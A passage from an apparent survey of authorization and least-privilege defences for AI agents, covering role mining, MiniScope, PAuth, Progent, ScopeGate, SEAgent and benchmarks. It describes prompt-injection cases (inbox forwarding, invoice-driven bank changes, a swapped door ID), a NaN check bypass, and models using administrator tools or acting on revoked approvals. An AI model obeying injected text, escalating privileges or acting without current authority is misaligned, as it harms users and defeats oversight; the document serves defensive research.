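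Microsoft publishes a risk level from 1 to 4 for almost every permission, but using these levels as weights often doesn't distinguish between the alternatives. For example, two permissions can each authorise listing and creating permission grants for applications. One reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which programs call Graph) and the other reaches 11, but Microsoft puts both at level 4. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which is sensible because the choice depends on which risks the company most wants to avoid.

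### Packing permissions into roles

Every role is one more for a company to maintain, so there is a reason to use as few as possible. *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (2024) traces the resulting problem, called role mining, to a 2007 paper by Vaidya, Atluri and Guo. Given the permissions each account has, the task is to find the smallest number of roles that reproduces them exactly. In the notation of *Constrained Role Mining* (2012), slightly simplified, the roles must satisfy

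UPA[i, j] = OR over all roles h of (URA[i, h] AND RPA[h, j]).

UPA[i, j] is true if account i has permission j, URA[i, h] if account i has role h, and RPA[h, j] if role h contains permission j.

Suppose one agent checks contracts and needs to read orders and contracts. Another checks deliveries and needs to read orders and delivery records. A third agent approves payments and needs to read all three. Two roles are enough, because the approval agent can hold both checkers' roles. If the company allows only one role, that role must include all three permissions, and each checking agent gets one it doesn't need.

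Vaidya, Atluri and Guo proved that finding the smallest number of roles is NP-hard. Deciding whether k roles are enough is NP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Ene, Horne and colleagues report that even approximate versions of such problems are this hard, but that they could solve the cases that arose in practice within minutes. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle for a company with a few dozen agents.

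*Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024) covers versions of the problem in which the new roles can give an account permissions it lacked before or take away ones it had. An extra permission is a potential security problem, while a missing one may prevent the account from doing part of its work. Allowing more of either can reduce the number of roles, so a company has to decide which mistake it would rather make for each account.

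Role mining also treats the existing permissions as correct. If the approval agent has 40 permissions and needs 11, a perfect solution still gives it roles that add up to the same 40, so the company has to remove the 29 unneeded permissions before grouping the rest into roles.

### Unknown tasks and access logs

Trimming an agent's permissions is difficult because nobody can list all its tasks in advance, especially for the general-purpose agents that *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) discusses. Xu also cites Schneider's 2003 argument that the smallest sufficient set of permissions is not computable in general.

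Companies therefore have to estimate what an agent needs, or decide it again for each task.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining access logs | The permissions the agent has used | A shorter permanent list | It removes a permission that a rare task needs |
| Deriving permissions from the task | The user's request or the agent's plan | Permissions for that task | The request is vague, or an attacker has changed the plan |
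| Letting a model write and update the policy | The request, the available tools and what the agent has read | Rules about tools and their arguments | The attacker's text influences an update |
| Issuing a credential for one task | A list of the permissions the task needs | A credential that soon stops working | The list is too broad, or the credential outlasts the task |

To mine access logs, an administrator records an account's activity for a fixed period, lists the permissions the account used and removes the others. Suppose the approval agent has 40 permissions. Logs for the 90 days from 1 July to 28 September show that it used 9 of them.

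Apparent excess = 40 − 9 = 31, or 77.5%.

On the last day of each quarter, however, the agent reconciles approved orders with the company's accounts. This takes 2 permissions that it uses for nothing else. It last did so on 30 June, the day before the log begins. If the agent really needs all 9 permissions in the log, then

true excess = 40 − (9 + 2) = 29, or 72.5%.

The administrator trims the account to 9 permissions on 29 September, and the reconciliation fails the next day.

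The formal problem would have allowed this mistake. If the agent handles 1,000 tasks a quarter and the reconciliation is one of them, the 9 permissions complete 99.9% of the tasks, which meets a 99% requirement. The company has to set a separate requirement for each type of task, or count a failed reconciliation as much worse than a delayed order.

The administrator was also unlucky, because a 90-day log misses the reconciliation if it starts on only two of the 92 days in that quarter. But a yearly task falls outside three-quarters of all 90-day periods. If a need arises at random, once every 90 days on average, a 90-day log misses it with probability e⁻¹, or about 37%.

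Longer logs record more of these tasks, but relying on them also keeps permissions for work the agent no longer does. And if an attacker steered the agent in August, the permissions the attacker used will look necessary. Before removing the 31 permissions, the administrator should ask the purchasing team what each one is for and keep a quick way to restore any that turn out to be needed.

### Deriving permissions from the task

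Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, compute permissions from the agent's plan instead of its history. MiniScope is a program that sits between an agent and services such as Gmail and Slack, and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent. It works as follows:

1. MiniScope uses each service's public documentation to learn which scopes authorise which methods, such as reading or deleting an email.
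2. The agent receives a request and submits a plan of tool calls.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan and keeps any the user has already granted.
4. If the plan needs more scopes, the user can refuse them or allow them once, for the session or permanently.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and attaches the real credential only if the call passes.

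The solver handles overlapping permissions, which are common. Google Calendar offers more than one way to authorise 24 of its 37 methods. By default, the solver weights each scope by the number of methods it allows, so reading a message and deleting one count the same. Developers can supply other weights.

Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models that chose scopes for the same plans. The proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the least permissive sufficient set 70% to 83% of the time, while two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. The excess was often small, with GPT-5's choices allowing 3% to 12% more methods than necessary on average. On requests involving several applications, an agent took 4.9 seconds without any controls, 5.2 seconds with MiniScope and 20.5 seconds with GPT-5 choosing the scopes.

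The solver also found excess permissions in products in use. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 were enough, and the extra methods allowed it to change and delete email although it advertised only read access. This was one of six such cases among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors that Zhu and colleagues examined in 2025.

MiniScope's evaluation did not measure attack success, and language models wrote all the test requests. MiniScope also can't restrict access more finely than the service's scopes. If a scope allows payments, an attacker can change the amount or the recipient without a new permission.

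*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang et al., 2026) addresses that weakness with PAuth, a system that authorises a specific call with specific values. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the request, and both banks receive it. A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program, and conventional code uses that program to work out which transfer Chase should expect.

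When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns a signed value of $1,200. Chase verifies the signature, checks that the balance is over $1,000 and calculates that the payment should be $300. It accepts a transfer of $300 to the Citi account. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them based on AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for instance by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and prompted the user about them. It let 71 of the 100 tasks through without a prompt as originally worded. The other 29 were vague, either referring to a file or leaving out a detail such as the time of a booking. After the researchers rewrote those, PAuth let all 100 through without a prompt. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038, and each server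 has to do its own translation.

These results show that exact comparison works when the translation is right. Sharma and colleagues argue that a wrong translation would nearly always block a legitimate call, because it would be very unlikely to match an attacker's values by chance. That holds for a wrong amount, but if the translation dropped a condition such as the $1,000 threshold, Chase would accept a payment the user had ruled out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that a manipulated prompt could request more authority than the user intended. PAuth assumes that users review each task carefully before submitting it, and it requires them to show the whole request to every server involved.

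*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) introduces a system of the same name that attaches permissions to resources. A user might grant an agent permission to read the calendar for June 2026. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the calendar application identifies the dates the call involves, and AC4A compares them with the grant. In a demonstration, the agent could read June but not July, and couldn't add an event to either month. The same permission works in a browser, where AC4A hides the parts of a page the agent isn't allowed to see.

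Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A with case studies but report no rates of attack success or task completion. They also leave open which permissions a task should have. The main practical limitation, in their view, is that someone has to write and maintain the functions that connect calls to resources. AC4A also can't yet express a simple limit on an amount, so the approval agent's $10,000 ceiling would need its own resource type.

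### Letting a model write the policy

Some tasks become clear only after the agent has started. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Until the agent opens that email, nobody can say which tools it needs. Progent therefore lets a model write the rules and revise them as the task unfolds:

1. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules about which tools the agent may call with which arguments.
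2. Ordinary code checks every call and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. After each call, the model decides whether the rules might need changing, without seeing what the tool returned. Only if it decides that they might does it read the result and propose new rules.
4. A solver, which is conventional software for logical problems, compares the new rules with the old ones.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

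A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Alice's list includes instructions to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack, so the first expansion is legitimate. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If that instruction fools the model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding, the solver detects another expansion.

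On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents still completed their legitimate tasks at a high rate.

Both tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore show how well GPT-4o wrote the rules, but they provide little evidence about the solver, whose guarantee depends on somebody refusing bad expansions. On AgentDojo, the rules written before the agent had read anything alone reduced the attack rate to 2.5%.

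*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for relying on a prompted model to update its policies, and warns that people make mistakes when they write policies themselves. The solver limits the harm from a bad update but can't detect a policy that was too broad from the start. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

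### Credentials for one task

Permissions that exactly fit a task are excessive once the task ends. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call from enforcing least privilege over a permission's whole lifetime. A system can check every call correctly and still leave the agent with permissions it no longer needs. AC4A has this weakness because its permissions last until somebody removes them. In Sharma and Grossman's example, a user lets an agent change one calendar event, and the agent can then delete another event on the same date.

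The remedy is to issue a credential when a task starts and revoke it when the task ends. Multiplying the number of permissions the approval agent has by the number of days it holds them in a 92-day quarter gives a rough measure of the benefit.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Permission-days |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 permissions, all quarter | 40 × 92 | 3,680 |
| The 11 it needs, all quarter | 11 × 92 | 1,012 |
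| 9 all quarter, and 2 on the day of the reconciliation | 9 × 92 + 2 × 1 | 830 |

Removing the 29 unneeded permissions reduces exposure far more than issuing the last 2 for a single day. Weighting permissions by risk could change the comparison, because permission to alter the company's accounts may be more dangerous than the other nine together.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares a broad bearer token with tokens that list the actions and resources allowed for one task. The service checks each request against the list, and the model cannot write or extend the list. A version that also binds the token to a key passed all eight planned tests, including the use of a stolen token without its key and a repeated request.

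The researchers wrote the lists themselves and reviewed them beforehand. VotalAI's broker had the same advantage in its tests. Such credentials enforce a scope well, but something else has to supply it. Supplying the scope is easy for the quarterly reconciliation, because the work is the same each time and a calendar can trigger the credential. It is much harder for an order that begins with an email from a vendor. The credential can also expire halfway through a slow task, so developers are tempted to make it last longer than most tasks need.

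### Can a model propose its own permissions?

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, objects that the protection is circular if the model sets its own scope. An injected instruction that corrupts a tool call can also corrupt the scope that was supposed to block that call. For example, an instruction in a vendor's invoice could direct the approval agent to request permission to change bank details and then to change them.

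MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for whatever plan it receives, so even an exact minimum for a malicious plan includes the permissions the attack needs. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly calculates that the plan now requires full access to Gmail. It prompts the user to approve that access, and only the user's refusal prevents the deletion.

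One response is to derive the scope only from the user's request, before the model reads anything else. PAuth's translating models have no access to outside data, and Progent writes its initial rules from the request and the list of tools. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does the same for coding agents, setting an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available.

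This removes the attacker's influence as long as the request itself contains none of the attacker's text, but Zhu and colleagues note that users sometimes paste in text from web pages. The approach also prevents the agent from acting on needs it discovers later, such as those in Alice's to-do list. PAuth's questions about 29 of the 100 original tasks give some idea of how often requests leave something out. The problem is worse for the intake agent, which may have no trusted request at all because its work begins with emails from strangers.

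A company can also let the model propose permissions within a limit written by people. If the model proposes S and the limit is C, the agent receives S ∩ C. An attacker who controls the proposal can obtain everything in C, but nothing more. But C has to cover every task the agent might legitimately do, so whoever writes it still has to find the smallest sufficient set of permissions.

Progent offers a weaker form of this limit. People can write a general policy that overrides the model's rules, so the model can't allow a call that the general policy forbids. If the general policy has no rule matching a call, the model's rules apply, so the protection covers only calls that someone thought to forbid. Shi and colleagues deliberately forbade no calls in the AgentDojo tests.

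Mellafe Zuvic goes further and wants no model to write any part of the policy, even as a draft. This ban seems stricter than necessary if the model drafts from trusted documents and a person checks the result. It would also rule out PAuth and Progent. People would have to write and maintain every rule, and the agent couldn't take on a task nobody had foreseen.

The remaining option is to ask a person whenever the agent needs more access. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the kind of user. At those rates, an agent that handles 200 requests a day would ask 36 to 120 questions. Shi and colleagues report that 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, but this figure isn't comparable to MiniScope's because it is a share of updates, not requests.

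People who see too many such questions start to approve them without reading, which is called approval fatigue. Zhu et al. and Sharma et al. both give it as a reason to ask less often, but neither measured it. Zhu et al. used simulated users, and in Progent's main tests every request was approved. These studies therefore don't show how many malicious requests a tired purchasing manager would let through.

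*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends counting the burden on users when evaluating authorization systems. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggests letting an agent's authority change, with more friction for more consequential changes. The approval agent could then open one more contract without asking anyone, but changing a vendor's bank details would require the manager's approval on a device the agent can't reach.

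## Keeping an agent within its permissions while it works

Suppose the approval agent now has exactly the permissions it needs. One lets it pay approved orders, and another lets it use an administrator's override for corrections the ordinary payment tool can't make. The agent can still pay a fraudster, because the permission to pay doesn't specify a recipient. It can also act on a manager's approval an hour after the manager withdrew it. When the ordinary tool returns a temporary error, the agent can use the override instead of retrying. Its permissions allow all of this, so the company needs further checks while the agent is working.

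### Offering a tool and authorizing a call

An agent's developer chooses which tools the model can call, a practice Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. It works well for tools the agent should never use, because the runtime won't run a tool it doesn't offer. For the tools it does offer, the runtime usually checks only the form of a call, and a payment to a fraudster's account has the same form as a payment to a vendor's. Telling the two payments apart requires per-call authorization.

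In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents. The audit found that none of them has, by default, a check that compares the actual values in a call with a policy before the tool runs and refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

When a model requests a tool, LangChain and its companion LangGraph look it up by name, usually check the form of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach callbacks to observe a call, but they can't rely on a callback's return value to block it. Human approval is optional. LlamaIndex works similarly. If the model requests a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but raises no security alert. The risk is greatest with the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. A developer can limit the toolkit to certain actions and give it a restricted key, but within those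 limits it forwards the amount, the customer and other values as the model wrote them.

Mellafe Zuvic treats these as documented design choices, not vulnerabilities. The audit did not cover checks that Stripe's servers may add. A general toolkit can't come with a list of the bank accounts a company has verified, so the company has to supply that policy. But the toolkit could block payment tools until somebody supplies one. With the current defaults, a developer who forgets this step gets an agent whose model in effect authorizes its own payments.

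### One payment call, step by step

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, is a program that sits between the model and its tools. It contains no language model, and its rules come from a policy that people write and the model can't change. It checks each call in this order:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Each restricted argument, such as a bank account, must match a value on its approved list.
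3. If the call moves money, the amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
4. If the policy requires an idempotency key, the runtime must have supplied one. This key identifies one intended action, so the receiving service can recognise a repeat.

ScopeGate denies a call that fails any of these checks, and also denies it if the check itself causes an error.

Suppose the payment tool takes an order number, a bank account and an amount. The approval agent calls it for order 4471, with the vendor's account and $9,400. ScopeGate allows the call because the policy lists the tool, the account is on the approved list, the amount is below the $10,000 ceiling, and the runtime has supplied a key. If an injected instruction had made the model enter an account that wasn't on the approved list, ScopeGate would have blocked the call. It doesn't read invoices, so a persuasive invoice wouldn't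 have changed the result.

ScopeGate would still allow the false $9,800 order from a vendor already on file, because the account and the amount are both acceptable.

The ceiling also applies to each call separately, so ten false orders at $9,900 would cost $99,000. *AGATE* (2026), another design for checking agents' calls, adds limits on the total amount and the number of uses, and each approved call counts against both. If several agents share these limits, the system has to check what remains and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out. Otherwise, two agents could both claim the same remainder.

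According to the same survey, a service may treat an agent's retry as a new request. Conventional software repeats a failed request with the same idempotency key, but after a timeout an agent may split the request, change its arguments or switch to another tool. ScopeGate checks only that a key is present, so the runtime should derive the key from the order number to ensure that every attempt to pay order 4471 has the same key.

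### Tests of ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call against a mock payment system, and the account changed. ScopeGate denied the same call at the second check.

ScopeGate then faced 48 prepared attempts to get around its rules, with invisible characters, lookalike letters, altered tool names and strange amounts. None succeeded against the final version. An earlier version had let one through, in which the amount was NaN, a special value that means "not a number". That version compared the amount with the ceiling in the obvious way:

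deny if amount > ceiling.

Any such comparison with NaN is false, so the rule did not deny the call. The corrected rule states what an acceptable amount is:

allow only if amount is finite and 0 ≤ amount ≤ ceiling.

In another test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate denied all of them. Another nine attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were legitimate calls, which ScopeGate allowed.

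An exact comparison with a short list is hard to bypass, so these tests mainly check for programming mistakes. They revealed a serious one, so they are worth running. They provide much less evidence about how often ScopeGate refuses legitimate calls. It allowed all ten calls in the main test of legitimate use, but even if those ten were a random sample of real calls, it would still allow all ten about 6% of the time if its true refusal rate were 25%.

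### How often models attempt unauthorized calls

Mellafe Zuvic also reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized action after reading an injected instruction that presented the action as necessary for the user's task. The average rate was 60.3% for twelve cheaper models and 18.9% for fifteen flagships. In a separate comparison of wordings, Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials with a crude instruction and 45.9% with one that fitted the task.

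The rates measure attempts in a sandbox, where they could do no harm. They don't show how often attackers try this against real companies or how often a payment would get past other controls. One person wrote the test cases, which each lasted a single turn, and Mellafe Zuvic chose which models to count as cheap. Individual models also varied widely around the averages. GPT-4o mini attempted the action every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, while some flagships had high rates. A company that moves its purchasing agent to a cheaper model should therefore test that model and expect the checks outside the model to matter more.

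### Rules about what influenced a call

SEAgent examines what led to a call, whereas ScopeGate examines the call itself. Ji and colleagues proposed SEAgent in January 2026 in response to attacks such as the one on the smart lock. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which a central policy governs programs that can't change that policy.

An administrator first labels every tool, agent and document database. A tool's labels record where it acts (locally, on outside systems or in the physical world), whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the action is. They also record whether its results are trustworthy and whether they are private. Agents are labeled for trustworthiness, and databases for trustworthiness and privacy.

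While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of who has sent information to whom. Before a tool runs, it compares the graph with its policies. Each policy has a path to look for, a condition on the labels along that path, and an action, which is to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. One policy reads roughly as follows:

deny if an untrusted agent → anything → a tool of more than low sensitivity.

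The middle of the path can include any number of other agents, so an untrusted agent can't avoid the rule by getting a trusted one to make the call. SEAgent checks its most specific policies first and applies the first match. If nothing matches, it allows the call, so a missing rule lets through an attack that ScopeGate would refuse.

Ji and colleagues tested four such policies on two prompt-injection benchmarks. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, which they extended with poisoned document databases, SEAgent again stopped every attack. For messages between agents, they tested only the smart-lock example, because no large benchmark existed.

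The zeros depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked. They also follow fairly directly from the rules, because the attacks need untrusted content to reach a sensitive tool and the rules forbid that. The amount of legitimate work the rules block matters more. In the purchasing system, every order begins with a stranger's email. If the company labels the mailbox as untrusted, a rule like this could block genuine payments along with fraudulent ones.

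An example from Ji and colleagues shows why this is hard to avoid. A homeowner asks an agent to give door access to their daughter, whose ID is in a recent message. An attacker adds text to the message, replacing her ID with the attacker's. CaMeL, an earlier defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls in advance, let the attacker in because the attack changed only the ID and not the sequence. A rule against acting on untrusted messages would stop the attacker but also keep the daughter out. A list of approved IDs would keep her out too if her ID was new. The owner has to confirm the ID, which SEAgent can request through its "ask" action.

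To measure how often SEAgent wrongly blocks tasks, Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark, API-Bank, with 214 tasks. SEAgent wrongly blocked two, both of which involved reading Wikipedia and then making a medical appointment or saving health data. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would unblock the tasks, but it would also let attackers use Wikipedia to reach the agent, since anyone can edit it.

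SEAgent scored higher than an unprotected agent on tasks that used one tool or at least three, but lower on tasks that used two (71.3% against 79.3%). To keep an attack in one request from affecting later ones, it clears the agents' context after each request and uses a separate memory component to restore what the next request needs. With that component switched on, it scored 50.0% on two-tool tasks, against 74.4% for the unprotected agent. SEAgent's labels also don't change automatically, so an agent that an attacker takes over keeps its "trusted" label until somebody changes it.

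### Approvals that no longer hold

SEAgent's "ask" prompt has an option to always allow the same pattern, which creates a permanent exception. A user who chooses it on Monday may not want it to apply on Friday. Ordinary approvals can also become outdated. Suppose a manager approves an order at 10:00 and withdraws it at 10:20, while the agent is still collecting documents. If the runtime relies on the 10:00 decision, the agent will pay at 10:30. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

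*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The developers have since fixed all of the flaws. In five cases, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw would run an approved script even after somebody had rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the user couldn't see. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common the problem is in other products.

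Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models detect a loss of authority. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, and one of these stopped holding partway through the task.

| Model | Unauthorized changes, no notice | After a notice | With a status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
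| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |

In the first column, the models often could not discover the change. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also missed more than half of the changes that their tools could have revealed. With a status tool, GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in only 12. Notices help, but a manager can withdraw an approval after the model's last check, so the service that carries out the action also has to check that the approval is still valid.

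Santos-Grueiro calls this commit-time authorization. The service confirms the approval and makes the change in one indivisible step, so nobody can withdraw the approval in between. It also needs one complete justification for the exact change. Suppose a record has moved from version 7 to version 8. Approval 3, which covers version 7, is still live, but approval 4, which covers version 8, has been revoked. If the service checks separately whether any approval is live and whether anyone approved version 8, both checks pass, even though no live approval covers version 8.

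LangChain's optional approval step doesn't recheck an approval before running the tool. In one test, the facts changed while a call was waiting for approval, and LangChain made all 28 changes without valid authority. The system refused all 28 when Santos-Grueiro's check was added. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

The check also refused some harmless work. The test policy tied each approval to the whole record, so editing an unrelated field cancelled the approval. When sixteen programs tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other fifteen needed new authorization. If one service holds the approvals and another holds the records, the first issues a short-lived reservation, which works until it expires, even after a revocation. Revocation also cannot recall information that an agent has already sent.

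Other proposals tie an authorization to more of the circumstances in which it was granted. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that binds an authorization to the exact parameters of an action and to a numbered period, and rejects authorizations from earlier periods. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines whether an authorization should remain valid after the agent's model or memory changes. *Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes giving a coding agent access to an extra file for one part of a task and revoking that access when the part ends.

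### Choosing a stronger tool than necessary

An agent with current authorization may still have several permitted ways to do a job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark for testing which one it chooses. Each of the 544 scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, and a second call succeeds. A model fails if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

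In one scenario, a user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B tried an ordinary enrolment tool and received an error message with an instruction to try again. It then used an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

Six of the eleven models in the main test failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest failure rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed in less than 10%. All of these models are now at least several months old. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

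Training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests reduced its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. An agent that forces a student's enrolment is carrying out a legitimate request, so it has no harmful request to refuse.

Yang and colleagues then trained models to prefer weaker tools. The models learned first from worked examples, then from simulated tasks that rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised them for using powerful ones too early. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. A written instruction to use the least privilege helped less, especially after errors. The training tasks were new, but as in the benchmark, their ordinary tools failed once and then worked. The models may therefore have partly learned that retrying works,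 which is less often true of real tools.

### Showing agents how powerful their tools are

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested a simpler remedy in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool's description giving its access type and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tested a written instruction to use the least privilege, both alone and with the labels.

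| Model | Powerful tool used too early: no help | Labels | Labels and instruction | Finished without a powerful tool: no help | Labels | Labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 14.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
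| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 41.4% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The largest improvement from labels alone was 19.3 percentage points, for Qwen3.5-397B. Labels in the same format that gave response times instead did not reduce the rate for any model, so the improvement came from the information about privilege.

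The last three columns are less encouraging. With labels alone, the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B finished without a powerful tool rose by only 2.7 points. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and used a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once, got an error from each and then used the same powerful tool. The benchmark no longer counts that use as a failure. When the model was also given the instruction, it tried the first ordinary tool a second time, and the call succeeded.

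The models also left tasks unfinished for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often stopped after three errors and reported the problem, which may be what the user would want. Llama-3.1-8B often called tools that didn't exist.

Labels can't replace enforcement, because a compromised agent can ignore them. Even with labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios. The labels also have to come from a source attackers can't edit. Two models still improved when 30% of the label values were random, so labels needn't be perfect to help, but this result also suggests that a model might follow a false label.

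Enforcement can't replace the labels either. If the approval agent sometimes needs the override, a check that only verifies the agent's permission to use it will allow it every time. Labels and a clear instruction can make an honest agent use the override less often. A stricter rule, such as requiring the manager's approval for each override, would also work against an attacker. If the agent never needs the override, the company should remove it.

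### Harm that satisfies every rule

A check that examines one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent whose disclosures were each permitted but, in 22 of 60 runs, added up to more than the user had agreed to. A check that tracked earlier disclosures stopped this completely, much as a running total stops an attacker from splitting a large payment into small ones.

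Pandey and colleagues also prove that another kind of harm can't be detected by checking a single run. Suppose an assistant is allowed to tell outsiders when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Monday and Tuesday are free, and Wednesday's appointment is either a routine meeting or a confidential job interview. The assistant offers Monday if the appointment is the meeting and Tuesday if it is the interview. Both offers are true and permitted, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell from the day offered which appointment it is.

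The policy has to compare two runs, t and t′. If both have the same task and the same information that the assistant may share, then it requires

disclosed(t) = disclosed(t′).

A single run always satisfies this requirement, because its disclosure can only be compared with itself. A monitor that examines runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, so it misses every violation. A better model wouldn't help. Nine language models almost always approved the actions when they saw them individually, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together.

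Comparing runs is difficult because a model may offer different days by chance. A tester has to change the secret, repeat the task many times and look for a statistical difference. A company can do this before deployment for a few important secrets, but can hardly do it before every email. The alternative is to accept false alarms, for example by blocking all messages after the assistant reads confidential details.

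### Rules, refusals and delay

Somebody has to write the rules for each of these systems. ScopeGate needs an approved list for every restricted argument, and SEAgent needs labels for every tool. *MetaPermit* (2026) reduces this work by having a language model judge five facts about each call, such as whether the user's request justifies the recipient. Fixed rules then turn those judgements into a decision. An attacker has to mislead the model into a combination of wrong judgements, and two of the five depend only on the user's request. This is harder than persuading a model to answer "allow", but MetaPermit still gives a weaker guarantee than an exact list of accounts.

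Defences that are about equally strict can differ widely in how much useful work they let agents do. *Ajar* (2026) measured five defences on AgentDojo by how many unnecessary calls each allowed, weighted by the harm each call could do. Two of the defences differed by less than 0.009 on that measure, but by 37 percentage points in the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed. A buyer who compares only attack rates could easily choose the less useful defence.

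Simple checks add little delay. SEAgent's policy check took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average, far less than a call to a language model. Checks that rely on another model or a person take much longer, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that one session may include hundreds of tool calls. The paper discusses giving low-risk calls a quick check and the rest a full one, but warns that an attacker could flood the full check with borderline calls until legitimate ones have to wait. Reusing earlier decisions also saves time, but the agent may then act on outdated approvals. A purchasing agent reads far more documents than it makes payments, so the company can run a full, fresh check on every payment without adding much delay overall.
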